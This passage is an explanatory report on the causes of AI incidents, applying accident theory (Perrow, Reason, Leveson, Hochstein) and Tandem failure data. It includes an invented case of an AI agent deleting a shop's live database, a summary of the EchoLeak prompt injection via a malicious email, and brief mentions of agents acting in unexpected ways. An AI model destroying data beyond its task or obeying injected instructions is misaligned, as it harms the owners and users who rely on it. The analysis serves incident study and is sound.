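# Why highly reliable AI systems still fail: model, operator, integration and organisational causes

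## What counts as a model, operator, integration or organisational failure

An artificial intelligence (AI) system in everyday use includes a trained model that turns inputs into outputs, software and permissions that connect the model to data and tools, people who use or watch over the system, and an organisation that decides how all of this will run. Any of these can contribute to an incident, meaning an event in which the system caused harm or did something its owners had not authorised or could not accept. Engineers tend to address the most common cause of incidents first, so the incidents that remain tend to have a different mix of causes. Better models might therefore leave incidents that come mainly from operators, integration or management.

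Incident records are the evidence for whether model failures have become rarer, but investigators choose how to label each event. The recorded number of model failures can therefore change simply because investigators classify the same events differently.

### Faults, failures and incidents

Computer engineers settled much of the basic vocabulary well before current AI systems existed. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. A fault can lie dormant until something activates it, and many errors never cause a failure.

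Under this scheme, a service can comply with its specification and still fail if the specification described the task badly. The word "adjudged" also means that somebody has to decide what the fault was, and their decision depends partly on where they draw the boundary of the system. For example, they may count an engineer at an approval screen as part of the system or as part of its surroundings.

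A failure need not become an incident. If a model gives a wrong answer and a checker discards it, the model has failed but no one is harmed. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that official definitions differ on how much has to go wrong for an event to count as an incident. The OECD and the European Union's AI Act require actual harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, also includes near misses, and California's law SB 53 covers some deceptive behaviour by advanced models before any harm follows. If an agent deletes a database and the owner restores it from a copy within a minute, the deletion is an incident in the broad sense because nobody authorised it, but a collection that requires actual harm might well leave it out.

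### One deletion, four causes

In one invented case, a retailer uses an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks through software tools, to maintain its online shop. An engineer asks the agent to repair a timeout setting. The agent changes the setting, but the error message persists, and the agent then issues a command to delete the shop's live database and build a new one. The harness, the software that gives the model its instructions and carries out its actions, has an administrator's credentials because the installer grants them by default. It shows the engineer a request for approval. She has nineteen other requests waiting and approves this one within seconds. The firm used to require a second engineer to review every deletion, but managers waived the rule in the spring to clear a backlog. The command deletes the database, and the shop loses a day of orders.

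A model failure is wrong behaviour by the trained model itself, given the inputs, tools and permissions its designers intended. Investigators can test for one by rerunning the task in the intended set-up. In this case, the designers meant the agent to edit only configuration files. With those permissions, the model would still have issued the delete command, but the database would have refused it. This is therefore a model failure, even though the rerun would have caused no harm. If the model had issued the command only because the harness passed on a garbled error message, the rerun would have gone well and suspicion would shift to the integration.

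The integration failed too. An integration failure is a fault in how the model is joined to prompts, data, tools, permissions, infrastructure or other software. Unlike an operator's mistake, it exists before anyone on duty starts the task, and it would be there whoever was on duty. The administrator's credentials fit that description and, in the older vocabulary, were a dormant fault from the day of installation.

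The engineer also made a mistake by approving a command she had not read. An operator failure is a mistaken or missing action by a person using or supervising the system at the time. We can separate her share in the failure from her employer's by asking what other competent engineers would have done with the same queue. If most would have stopped the command, the mistake is largely hers, but if most would have approved it, the firm had arranged the work so that somebody was going to. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's work to AI and repeats her stronger claim that operator error is a product of the environment in which it occurs. Taken literally, that claim would mean that nothing counts as an operator failure. Comparing the engineer with her peers keeps the category for cases where the individual made a difference.

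Finally, an organisational failure is a decision, incentive, procedure or gap in responsibility that made the other failures more likely or left them uncorrected. The managers' waiver was one because it removed a barrier (anything intended to stop a fault from becoming an incident). Perhaps nobody was assigned to check the installer's defaults, either. If so, the same credentials reflect both an integration failure and an organisational failure behind it.

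The four statements can all be true, but parties to real incidents argue over which to put first. This pattern is familiar in transport. *Evidence analysis*, from New Zealand's Transport Accident Investigation Commission (TAIC), gives the example of a pilot who selects the wrong control. The contributing factors could include the pilot's training, the airline's training system, the design of the control and the regulations on all of these.

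### Three ways of assigning a cause

If a hundred firms suffer this same incident, and in sixty of them a second reviewer would have stopped the deletion, the percentages a statistician reports will depend on the rule for assigning causes.

| Rule | Model | Integration | Operator | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last event before the harm | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Counterfactual test | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
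| All contributing causes, as a share of incidents | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All contributing causes, as a share of causes | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The rule of the last event attributes each incident to whatever came immediately before the harm. Here that is the approval, so all hundred incidents count as operator failures. An investigator who worked from the database's own log, where the final line is the agent's command, would record a hundred model failures instead. Neither method records any organisational failures, and this rule nearly always leaves them out, because organisational decisions, such as the one made here in the spring, tend to come months before the harm.

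Under the counterfactual test, a condition is a cause if the incident would not have happened without it. The model's command, the credentials and the approval all count as causes. The waiver counts only in the sixty firms where a second reviewer would have caught the problem, and somebody has to estimate that number. Oddly, the engineer's approval would no longer count as a cause if the harness had been set to approve every waiting request after ten minutes, because the deletion would then have gone ahead without her.

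A broader approach is to code all contributing causes, meaning any condition without which the incident would have been impossible, less likely or less severe. Under this rule, the waiver counts in all hundred firms. The same records can then be described as "the organisation contributed to every incident" or "the organisation accounts for a quarter of the causes". Investigators can always ask another "why", so they have to decide where to stop. Cedergren and Petersen (2011), in *Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations*, cite three practical stopping points from the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, only the first of which has to do with the evidence: investigators run out of information, reach a familiar kind of abnormal event that seems explanation enough, or reach something they know how to fix.

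### Investigators find what they look for

Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009), in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, read eight manuals for accident investigators. Each manual was based on assumptions about how accidents happen and which kinds of factor matter, and the researchers concluded that the causes an investigation finds reflect those assumptions. Those causes then typically became the list of specific problems to fix. Because the study examined manuals, it cannot show how much the choice of manual changes what investigators write.

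Cedergren and Petersen coded every sentence that named a cause in 35 railway accident reports from three Scandinavian investigation boards. Between 68 and 78 per cent of the causes concerned equipment, physical processes or the actions of staff, 19 to 27 per cent concerned the company and its management, and 3 to 5 per cent concerned regulators and other outside bodies. The proportions were similar across the boards, although two used formal methods consistently and the third used none in particular.

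The methods in use included MTO (man, technology, organisation). According to *Study on Developments in Accident Investigation Methods* (Hollnagel and Speziali, 2008), its premise is that investigators should give human, technical and organisational factors equal attention. Evidently, having such a method does not guarantee that they will. Most of the investigators had been train drivers, maintenance staff or traffic controllers, and interviews with two representatives of each board suggested that this background also influenced them, because they looked hardest at what they knew. Six interviews are weak evidence, and counting sentences measures attention more than causal weight, but the result fits the general principle of Lundberg et al., except that the bias here comes from the investigators rather than the manual.

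Investigating an event more than once does not necessarily uncover more of its causes. In *One event, three investigations*, Wrigstad, Bergström and Gustafson (2017) studied the death of a heart patient in a Swedish hospital in 2010, hours after staff had moved her to another intensive care unit to free a bed. The hospital investigated, the health regulator reviewed the hospital's work, and the national accident authority conducted a separate 33-month inquiry. The hospital and the accident authority each listed four causes. All eight fell within the roughly six hours between the transfer and the death, although the accident authority had noted 17 reports from 2006 to 2012 about heart monitoring in the same unit. None lay outside the hospital, although a shortage of beds had prompted the move. This agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be, because such official inquiries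 rely heavily on the hospital's own investigation.

In AI, a low count of organisational causes may therefore only reflect where the investigators stopped. Reporting forms can also limit which causes are recorded, before any investigation starts. Sidhu and colleagues quote a European Commission template that opens with "What went wrong with the system?", whereas the OECD's version includes human error and overreliance as categories.

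### A framework for AI agents

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes sorting the causes of AI agent incidents into three groups. System factors stay the same from one use to the next. They are training data and feedback, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), and the scaffolding, which is roughly what others call the harness. Contextual factors are specific to the occasion, such as an unclear task, a tool that fails or grants too much access, or false or malicious information. Cognitive errors, a term that does not imply a human-like mind, are visible flaws in what the agent did. The framework divides them into errors of observation, understanding, decision-making and execution of actions. These errors are the most immediate causes of the incident and arise from system and contextual factors.

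Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak as their worked example. It was a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported and Microsoft then fixed. A malicious email with hidden instructions could lead the assistant to disclose confidential data. The system factor was scaffolding that caught neither the malicious input nor the harmful output, and the contextual factor was the email, which was in an inbox the assistant could read. Ezell and colleagues leave open whether the model failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or distinguished them and complied anyway, so the cognitive error is unresolved. An investigator would need activity logs, the model's reasoning traces and Microsoft's records of its defences to resolve it, and the public advisories contained none of these.

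The three groups do not match the four classes. System factors, for example, include both training data, which belongs to the model class, and scaffolding, which belongs to integration. The larger difference is that the listed factors include neither a human approver nor the procedures of the firm that deploys the agent. In the case of the retailer's database, the delete command is a decision-making error and the credentials are excessive tool access, a contextual factor, but the engineer's approval and the managers' waiver have no obvious place. This is a little surprising, because the framework borrows from aviation methods whose top level is organisational influences. Ezell and colleagues do say that their lists are incomplete and invite additions. But an analyst who coded a thousand incidents from the current lists would find very few organisational causes, for the reason Lundberg and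 his colleagues gave.

### What "highly reliable" means

Avižienis and colleagues define reliability as continuity of correct service. In practice, engineers state it as a failure rate per unit of use, such as crashes per million miles for a car, failures per thousand tasks for an agent, or breakdowns per hour for a server. The rate holds only under conditions like those in which it was measured.

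Very low failure rates are hard to demonstrate by testing because they require so many trials. If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, its chance of getting through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is close to e^(−pn). To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below p, a tester needs that chance to be no more than 5 per cent, which requires about 3/p trials without a failure. That means about 3,000 tasks for a rate of one failure in a thousand tasks, and about 300 million miles for a rate of one fatal crash in 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take almost fourteen years to cover that distance, and a single fatal crash along the way would raise the requirement to about 470 million miles. Strictly, the count starts again whenever the developer changes the model. The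 calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use, which is doubtful wherever attackers are looking for inputs that no tester tried.

Dobbe takes from Leveson the lesson that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. It was not sufficient at the retailer, where the permission system and the approval screen both worked as configured. Conversely, an agent that fails one task in ten does little damage if it only has access to a copy of the data.

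Some AI systems can fairly be called highly reliable. Driverless taxis that keep to mapped districts are the clearest case, since they do one job and their fleets have covered enough miles for analysts to estimate rates for the more common kinds of crash. General-purpose agents are often not reliable enough to qualify. Ezell and colleagues called the agents of 2025 unreliable, citing their vulnerability to attacks, their tendency not to follow instructions and their compliance with malicious requests. Models have improved since then, but an agent that completes 99 tasks in 100 and handles a thousand a day still fails ten times a day. Its tasks also vary so much that a single failure rate is little help in predicting whether it will complete the next one. Nobody has yet reduced the most common cause of failure in such agents far enough for the remaining incidents to count as residual.

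## What theory predicts when one cause of failure becomes rarer

### When the rates of separate causes add

Suppose an AI system has 100 incidents per million tasks, and each incident has a single cause. The model causes 80 of them, integration 12, operators 5 and the organisation 3. The developer then releases a model that fails one twentieth as often, and nothing else changes.

| Cause | Old model, per million tasks | Share | New model, per million tasks | Share | New model, in ten million tasks |
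|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 80 | 80% | 4 | 16.7% | 40 |
| Integration | 12 | 12% | 12 | 50.0% | 120 |
| Operator | 5 | 5% | 5 | 20.8% | 50 |
| Organisation | 3 | 3% | 3 | 12.5% | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 100% | 24 | 100% | 240 |

The total falls from 100 to 24 incidents per million tasks. Integration still causes 12 incidents per million tasks, but its share of the total rises from 12 to 50 per cent. Anyone who saw only the percentages might wrongly conclude that the engineers had become less careful.

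If the developer cuts the model's rate by a factor of k, the other causes still contribute 20 incidents, so the total is 80/k + 20, or 24 for k = 20 and 20.8 for k = 100. Even a perfect model would cut the total only fivefold, from 100 to 20. (Computer engineers call the equivalent limit on speeding up a program Amdahl's law.) Priorities also change, because with the new model in place, halving integration failures would prevent six incidents per million tasks, whereas perfecting the model would prevent only four.

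Better systems also tend to attract more use. If people now give the system ten million tasks instead of one million, total incidents will rise from 100 to 240, and integration incidents from 12 to 120, even though each task is about four times safer. Without the number of tasks, someone reading a list of incidents cannot tell this system from one that is getting worse.

The example assumes the other failure rates stay constant, which may be unrealistic. Owners who trust a new model may give it harder tasks, wider permissions or less supervision, and integration failures per task would then rise too. Integration's share of failures rises in either case, so telling whether anything has got worse requires knowing its rate per task.

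### When an incident needs two causes at once

The deletion of the retailer's database required all three of the model's command, the excessive credentials and the engineer's approval, so adding up separate causes does not describe incidents like it.

The simplest case has a model and one barrier, such as a permission limit. If the model issues a harmful command in 1,000 of every million tasks, and the permission limit fails to stop one in ten of these commands, there are 100 incidents per million tasks. In general, the incident rate is m × b, where m is the rate of model faults and b is the probability that the barrier fails when a model fault occurs.

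A model with one twentieth of the faults would issue 50 harmful commands and cause five incidents. The total would also fall by a factor of twenty, and it would keep falling in proportion if faults became rarer still. With the old model, a permission limit that missed one harmful command in 200 instead of one in ten would also have reduced the total to five.

Percentage shares of responsibility have no useful meaning here. All of the original 100 incidents involved both a model fault and a failed barrier, and so do all of the remaining five. An analyst could assign 50 per cent to each cause, but the split would be the same whichever one had improved, so it could not help anyone decide what to fix.

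This calculation assumes that b stays the same while m falls. But b might rise, because the remaining faults may be subtle ones that the barrier also tends to miss, or because people who check a system's work may pay less attention when it seldom fails. If b rose from 10 to 40 per cent, a twentyfold fall in model faults would cut incidents only fivefold, from 100 to 20.

### Telling the two cases apart

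| Observation | If causes add | If causes multiply |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents after a large cut in model faults | Fall towards a floor | Fall in proportion |
| Integration incidents per million tasks after that cut | Stay the same | Fall with the model faults |
| Incidents with no model fault | Continue | Do not occur |
| Incidents that a better barrier prevents | The same number with any model | Fewer with a better model |

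An experimenter could test this directly by running the old and new models with the old and new permission limits, in all four combinations. Suppose each improvement halves the failures in the part it changes. In the additive example, the better model prevents 40 incidents, better integration prevents six, and both together prevent 46. In the multiplicative example, either improvement prevents 50, but both together prevent 75 instead of 100, because either one alone would have stopped some of the same incidents.

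Records of blocked commands are also useful. If a firm logs 900 blocked commands and 100 incidents, it can estimate that its barrier misses one harmful command in ten. If it records only the incidents, it cannot tell how many harmful commands the model issued or what share of them the barrier stopped.

Most real systems probably mix the two cases. An incident can happen by several routes, whose rates add, but each route may require several conditions, whose probabilities multiply. A better model reduces only the rate of routes that involve a model fault, so the shop could still lose a day of orders to a broken network connection.

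### Small failures that combine

Normal accident theory grew out of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania where over half of the reactor core melted. The sociologist Charles Perrow counts four failures in that accident in *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopaedia entry on his theory. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of these failures, but the four together produced misleading readings, and the operators made the situation worse by doing what they had been trained to do.

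Perrow's theory concerns systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts can affect one another in ways that designers and operators do not foresee. In a tightly coupled system, processes cannot be delayed, steps have a fixed order and there is little slack, so a failure spreads before anyone can intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since another lecturer can stand in for an absent one. A dam is tightly coupled, but its failures are easy to understand. Perrow expects that in a system with both properties, small failures will sooner or later combine and defeat the safeguards. He calls this a system accident, and considers it "normal" because it follows from the system's structure, however rare it is. Accidents in which a single component fails are far more common and, in his view, preventable.

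If components became more reliable and nothing else changed, system accidents, which come from combinations of faults, would make up a smaller share of the total. Suppose a system has 100 parts and each is faulty one thousandth of the time, independently of the rest. At any moment there are on average 0.1 faulty parts and about 0.005 pairs of parts that are faulty together. Making every part ten times more reliable reduces single faults tenfold and coinciding pairs a hundredfold. The share from combinations rises instead if barriers stop the single faults, if designers keep adding parts and connections, or if the faults are not independent.

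*The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) explains failures in terms of barriers. Reason, a psychologist, argued that many dangerous technologies had become largely protected against single failures. The disasters that still happened needed several conditions, each "necessary but singly insufficient". He divided the human contributions into active and latent failures. Active failures have an immediate effect and usually come from front-line staff, while latent failures may lie dormant for years until something triggers them. At the retailer, the approval was an active failure and the managers' waiver was a latent one. Reason thought that the greatest remaining danger came from latent failures accumulating in management and organisation, and that operators often supplied only the trigger.

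This multiplicative theory implies that organisational causes will be present in nearly every serious incident in a well-defended system. That differs from claiming that a growing share of incidents will be organisational instead of technical.

Reason supported it with an analysis of 180 significant events at nuclear plants, reported to an industry body in 1983 and 1984. The analysts found 387 root causes, of which they classed 52 per cent as human performance problems and 33 per cent as design deficiencies. Reason attributed only about 8 per cent of all causes to operators, and the majority to maintenance or to management decisions. The 8 per cent matches the share that the analysts coded as failure to follow procedures. If lack of knowledge or training also counted against operators, their share would be about 18 per cent, so the result depends partly on the coding. The data also come from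 a single period, so they cannot show that the mix changed as the plants' defences improved.

Reason did not yet regard his account as a workable theory. He compared latent failures to pathogens in the body and warned that the idea would fail if investigators could identify them only after an accident. Almost any organisation has an understaffed team or an outdated procedure. To show that these matter, someone would have to count them in advance and check whether organisations with more of them went on to have more accidents. Perrow similarly complains that investigations blame the conditions present at an accident without looking for plants that had the same conditions and no accident.

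The toxic gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people. Perrow reports that the US government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years with the same catastrophic potential. None caused a similar disaster, because other conditions were missing, such as an unfavourable wind or a large population nearby. An investigator who studied only Bhopal would not have known how often a release on that scale ends without disaster.

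Perrow does not count Bhopal, the Chernobyl reactor, the Challenger space shuttle or the Exxon Valdez oil spill as system accidents, because designers, managers and workers made large, avoidable mistakes in all of them. He attributes the persistence of such accidents to pressure for production, to investigations that blame the lowest-ranking staff, and to firms that leave the public to bear the consequences. So even his theory does not imply that the worst remaining accidents will be mysterious interactions, and many may be ordinary failures that somebody had a reason not to prevent.

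### Accidents in which every part works

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, object that Perrow and his critics both assume accidents begin with a failure. Their counterexample is NASA's Mars Polar Lander. As the spacecraft descended, its landing legs unfolded and produced spurious signals, which was expected. The software interpreted the signals as a touchdown, as its requirements specified, and shut down the engines, and the spacecraft crashed. The legs, the software and the engines had all met their specifications, but the designers had not considered how the legs and the software would interact.

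Leveson and colleagues therefore treat safety as a property of the whole system. They note that even reactors of the Chernobyl design had a calculated mean time between failures of 10,000 years. They also expect accidents from interactions to become more likely as systems grow more complex. In the additive example, these accidents would be part of the floor that remains after the model improves, and most would be integration failures.

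The same thing can happen between people. When the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, those responsible for the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo and the timetable had each made decisions that may have been correct from their own point of view. According to Leveson and colleagues, who draw on Rasmussen's analysis, they did not know how their decisions would interact. Reason's account emphasises an overworked crew who sailed with the bow doors open and managers who pressed them to keep to the schedule. The two accounts are compatible, but an analyst would record different causes depending on which one they used.

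*System safety engineering*, an essay on Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), describes her preferred method. Engineers first state the constraints that a system must satisfy, such as a maximum force with which a spacecraft may hit the ground. They then ask which controls maintain each constraint and how those controls could become inadequate. The method is useful to designers but gives only a weak prediction about residual incidents, because we can describe almost any accident afterwards as inadequate control. To test it, engineers would have to list the dangerous interactions before the system goes into service and then compare the list with what happens.

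### When safety measures cause incidents

Barriers are also parts of the system, and they can fail in new ways. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. The publisher's description of Perrow's *Normal Accidents* adds the example of Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped cause the disaster.

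Amalberti, Auroy and colleagues think this problem is characteristic of very safe industries (*Five System Barriers to Achieving Ultrasafe Health Care*, 2005). They put the risk of catastrophe per exposure at around one in 100 for the most daring surgery, around one in 10,000 for surgery as a whole, and below one in a million for civil aviation and nuclear power, though they intended these figures more as a ranking than as precise values. In the safest industries, accidents become too rare to show which precautions work, so organisations add new ones and never remove the old. European aviation regulators were issuing more than 200 new policies, guidance documents and rules a year, although the safety of commercial flying had not improved for years. Electronic protections against pilot error had also become an important cause of several near misses and accidents, because crews misunderstood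 the software's logic.

*Navigating Safety* (Amalberti, 2013) forecasts a rare but very severe kind of accident in which all the components have gradually weakened, until ordinary variation in operating conditions is enough to cause a disaster. In such an accident, perhaps nobody makes an identifiable error and no system truly breaks down. Amalberti argues that rules and standard procedures would contribute, because operators who always follow them lose the expertise to deal with surprises. The forecast is hard to check, since investigators who look for a weakened component after an accident will usually find one.

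In software, Hochstein (2017) proposed a more specific prediction in *A conjecture on why reliable systems fail*: once a system is reliable enough, most of its major incidents will involve either a manual intervention meant to deal with a minor incident or unexpected behaviour by a subsystem whose main purpose is reliability. He gave three examples from Amazon's cloud computing service. A 2017 outage involved staff who were investigating a slow billing system. In 2015, healthy storage servers took themselves out of service by following a protocol presumably meant to tolerate faults. The 2012 outage involved a memory leak in software that monitored the health of other servers.

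This pattern can arise from simple arithmetic. If a system would have 100 incidents per million tasks without a certain barrier, and the barrier prevents 90 per cent of them but causes two of its own, 12 incidents remain and the barrier causes one sixth of them. If the underlying incidents fall from 100 to five, the barrier leaves 0.5 of those and still causes two, so it causes 80 per cent of the remaining 2.5. It is still worth keeping, because there would be five incidents without it, so a high share of incidents from safety features is a poor argument for removing them. The barrier causes more incidents than it prevents only when the underlying rate falls below about 2.2 per million tasks.

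Three outages cannot establish what happens in most major incidents, especially as Hochstein chose them to illustrate a pattern he had already noticed. He also did not specify how reliable a system has to be for his conjecture to apply. The word "involve" is broad too. Reliable systems contain a lot of monitoring, backup and recovery software, so even a fault in a random place would often involve some of it. But unlike Amalberti's forecast, the conjecture is easy to test. Researchers could examine every major outage at several companies over several years and see whether repairs and safety features appear more often in the records of the more reliable systems.

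### The reply from high-reliability organisations

Some researchers doubted that serious accidents were inevitable, because they had found organisations that seemed to avoid them. *Organizing for Reliability* describes these organisations as complex, risky and short of time, yet "nearly error free" at their best. Todd La Porte and his colleagues at Berkeley studied American air traffic control, Pacific Gas and Electric's power system, and two nuclear aircraft carriers.

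Reason reports that these organisations changed how they worked when the pressure rose. In quiet periods, people followed rank and standard procedures. At busy times, whoever had the relevant skill took charge, and in an emergency everyone moved into roles they had rehearsed. If an air traffic controller had an unusually large number of aircraft on the screen, colleagues gathered behind the controller and silently pointed out dangers.

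This bears on a dilemma Perrow identified. Tight coupling calls for central control, because only the top of the organisation can see the whole system, but complexity calls for local decisions, because only the people nearby can understand an unexpected problem. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) summarises the reply that an organisation can keep its goals and culture central while leaving decisions to the people on the spot. If that is right, good management could lower the organisational and operator rates in the additive example along with the model's.

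Leveson and colleagues think the researchers studied unusually easy cases. Air traffic control is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled, with separate sectors and plenty of space between aircraft. The technology in these organisations was stable, and their staff understood it almost completely. Safety was either their purpose or, on aircraft carriers in peacetime, conflicted little with it. Most companies, by contrast, have to sell something, and they change their technology to compete. The researchers also selected organisations for their good records, so they could not show that the practices they observed had produced those records, since organisations with many accidents might have had the same practices.

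Even the good records are disputed. Karlene Roberts, a founder of the field, counted an organisation as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and had not. Dulac and colleagues reply that one can imagine a failure every second, so an organisation with an accident every day might qualify. They would compare accidents per unit of activity, and by that measure landing on an aircraft carrier is relatively dangerous. These objections are strong enough that we should treat the practices as promising, but not as proof that any organisation could achieve the same results.

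### Can normal accident theory be wrong?

It is not obvious what would refute Perrow's theory. A supporter can say that an accident in a complex system was bound to happen. If the system goes thirty years without one, the supporter can say that the accident has yet to come, or that the system was less tightly coupled than it looked.

Perrow saw part of this problem. In a passage that Leveson and colleagues quote, he concedes that he may have judged some industries' complexity and coupling partly by how often they had accidents. If so, the theory would fit those industries automatically. He recommends testing it on systems he had not considered, with more rigorous definitions.

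Leveson and colleagues argue that Perrow's theory already fails for the industries he considered. Aircraft and nuclear weapons are in his most dangerous category, yet commercial flying has a very low accident rate and no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. Mining is in a safer category but has always been dangerous. These examples are less damaging than they seem, because Perrow's claim concerns system accidents, and he says that accidents in mining are usually component failures. Leveson and colleagues also cite chemical plants as dangerous examples of manufacturing, which he places in a safe category, but he classes chemical plants separately, close to nuclear plants. A fair test would count only system accidents, but somebody would have to decide which accidents those are, and Perrow excludes any in which people made serious mistakes.

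Their more constructive suggestion is to measure the complexity and coupling of each design instead of assigning a whole industry to one category. Researchers could then test whether designs with higher scores have more accidents of the predicted kind. Until someone does this, the theory is more useful as a list of properties for designers to reduce than as a forecast.

High-reliability theory has a similar weakness. Williams and Yampolskiy describe an attempt by Shrivastava and colleagues to reconcile it with Perrow's theory by considering how organisations change over time. An organisation starts out careful, but a good record makes it complacent, and staff slowly depart from written procedures. Eventually it faces a sudden demand that it isn't prepared for. This account is plausible, but it lets supporters of high-reliability theory explain away any accident by saying that the organisation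 had already stopped being highly reliable.

Shrivastava and colleagues also remark that inevitability may not matter in practice, because the expected wait for an accident can exceed the life of the system. Whether it matters depends on how many systems there are. If a reactor has one serious accident every 10,000 years on average, the chance of one during a working life of 40 years is about 0.4 per cent. But 400 such reactors, each running for 40 years, would have 1.6 accidents between them on average. When AI systems perform the same kinds of task millions of times a day, even very unlikely combinations may soon appear.

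### Applying the theories to AI

In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) adapted Perrow's framework to AI. They judged current systems to be complex but not yet tightly coupled, because few of them connected one model to another, and they expected the coupling to increase. They also added two properties, availability and incompleteness. Availability means that almost anyone can run a model, whereas very few organisations can build a reactor. Incompleteness means that AI systems work only up to a certain level of accuracy and often fail on unfamiliar inputs.

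Bianchi and colleagues' prediction about coupling has held up well. Agents now routinely call other software and act on the results without waiting for a person. Their argument about complexity is mixed. They cite the 175 billion parameters of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, but Perrow's complexity is about unforeseen interactions, which the number of parameters measures poorly. Their machine translation example is better. Older translation programs worked in separate steps, with checks between them that could catch an error before it spread. A single neural network now does the whole job without those checks.

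The incidents they describe are not clearly normal accidents. In one, a child asked Amazon's voice assistant for a song and received pornography, which sounds like a single component misinterpreting a request. In another, children used the assistant to order toys without their parents' knowledge. Possibly nothing failed there. The assistant took the order and the shop filled it, but nobody had designed an adequate check on who was speaking. That case is closer to the Mars Polar Lander than to Three Mile Island. In a third, a translation system turned "good morning" into "attack them" and an innocent man was arrested. That seems to have required both a model failure and people who relied on the translation without checking it.

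Bianchi and colleagues recommend a confirmation screen to loosen the coupling in a car that takes spoken instructions through a language model. The screen would help only if people read it, and the retailer's engineer did not. A rule that delays every deletion by a day, or keeps a copy that the agent cannot reach, also loosens the coupling and works even when nobody is paying attention. Designers largely choose how tightly an agent is coupled to its surroundings, which supports Leveson's view that accidents are not inevitable in a whole category of technology.

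Williams and Yampolskiy offer a closer technical parallel from the automatic controllers of the 1970s and 1980s. Unlike simple controllers such as thermostats, which followed fixed rules, adaptive controllers estimated the equipment's behaviour as they ran and adjusted themselves to match. Some of these worked well for a long time, then suddenly began to oscillate and later recovered. While the equipment was stable, the controller received too little varied information to keep its estimates accurate, so they drifted. The oscillation supplied new information, and the estimates improved again. The long period without trouble contributed directly to the failure, through a mechanism engineers could identify. This is much better evidence of gradual weakening than a general statement about complacency. However, most language models do not keep adjusting their parameters during use, so the mechanism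 does not apply to them directly.

They also warn that tools that explain an AI system's behaviour can make an incident worse if the explanations are wrong. At Three Mile Island, conflicting readings from two pressure gauges added to the confusion. An explanation tool is a safety measure in Hochstein's sense, and its errors would matter most when operators had no other way to find out what was happening.

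The analogies with older technologies are weak in at least three places. First, nobody can write a complete specification for a general-purpose language model. Engineers could establish that the lander's software had met its requirements, but if an agent misreads an ambiguous instruction, investigators may disagree about whether the model failed, and so about whether the accident happened without any component failing.

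Attackers are another difficulty. Perrow and Reason were mainly concerned with weaknesses that line up by chance, but an attacker searches for inputs that get past both the model and the barrier. A barrier that independently misses one harmful command in ten has a 99 per cent chance of letting at least one through in 44 attempts. Multiplying the average failure rates of the model and the barrier would make a system under attack look much safer than it is.

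The theories also mostly describe systems whose designers have already brought single failures under control. General-purpose agents are not at that stage yet, so the model may well remain their largest cause of incidents when the contributions of each cause are added up. High-reliability practices are also harder to apply to AI, because they developed around stable technology that staff understood almost completely, while AI developers replace their models often and cannot fully explain how they work.

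Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, applies his conjecture to agents that repair software. He discusses a proposal by Boris Tane, who founded a company in this field, to have agents respond first when a service develops a fault and call a person only if they cannot fix it. Hochstein expects this to work in many cases, but he worries about a complex incident in which the agents attempt a repair, make the situation worse and keep trying. People who joined later would have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents had changed, perhaps while the agents were still making changes.

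This is still a forecast. Hochstein supports it with security incidents at OpenAI and Hugging Face in which OpenAI's agents pursued their goals in unexpected ways, but those were not failed repairs. One spectacular failure would not settle whether repair agents are worth using either. Suppose a firm has 1,000 minor faults a year and its staff let ten grow into major outages. If agents let only four grow, every major outage would involve a failed repair by an agent, as the conjecture predicts, but the firm would have six fewer major outages.

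## How causes shifted as computers, telephone networks and aircraft became reliable

Testing whether the mix of causes changes as a system improves requires years of records on the same kind of system, including the cause of each failure and the amount of use. Few such records exist. The best known come from Tandem Computers, an American firm that sold machines designed to keep running when parts broke.

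### Tandem computers in 1985

Tandem built its computers from duplicate modules. A module that detected a fault in itself stopped at once and a spare took over within seconds, so users noticed a short delay at most. *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (Gray, 1985) analysed the failures that customers reported to Tandem over seven months, from more than 2,000 systems with over 1,300 years of combined operation. Customers reported 166 failures, or one every 7.8 years per system. Gray, who worked at Tandem, thought they reported only about half of all failures, which would mean one every 3.8 years. Conventional systems typically failed every week or two.

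About a third of the failures came from new products that still had recurring problems. Gray excluded the affected systems, along with failures of discs that had no duplicate, and analysed the remaining 107 failures.

| Cause | Share of failures | Average time between failures | Failures per 1,000 system-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administration | 42% | 31 years | 32 |
| Software | 25% | 50 years | 20 |
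| Hardware | 18% | 73 years | 14 |
| Environment, such as power cuts | 14% | 87 years | 11 |
| Unknown | 3% | not given | not given |

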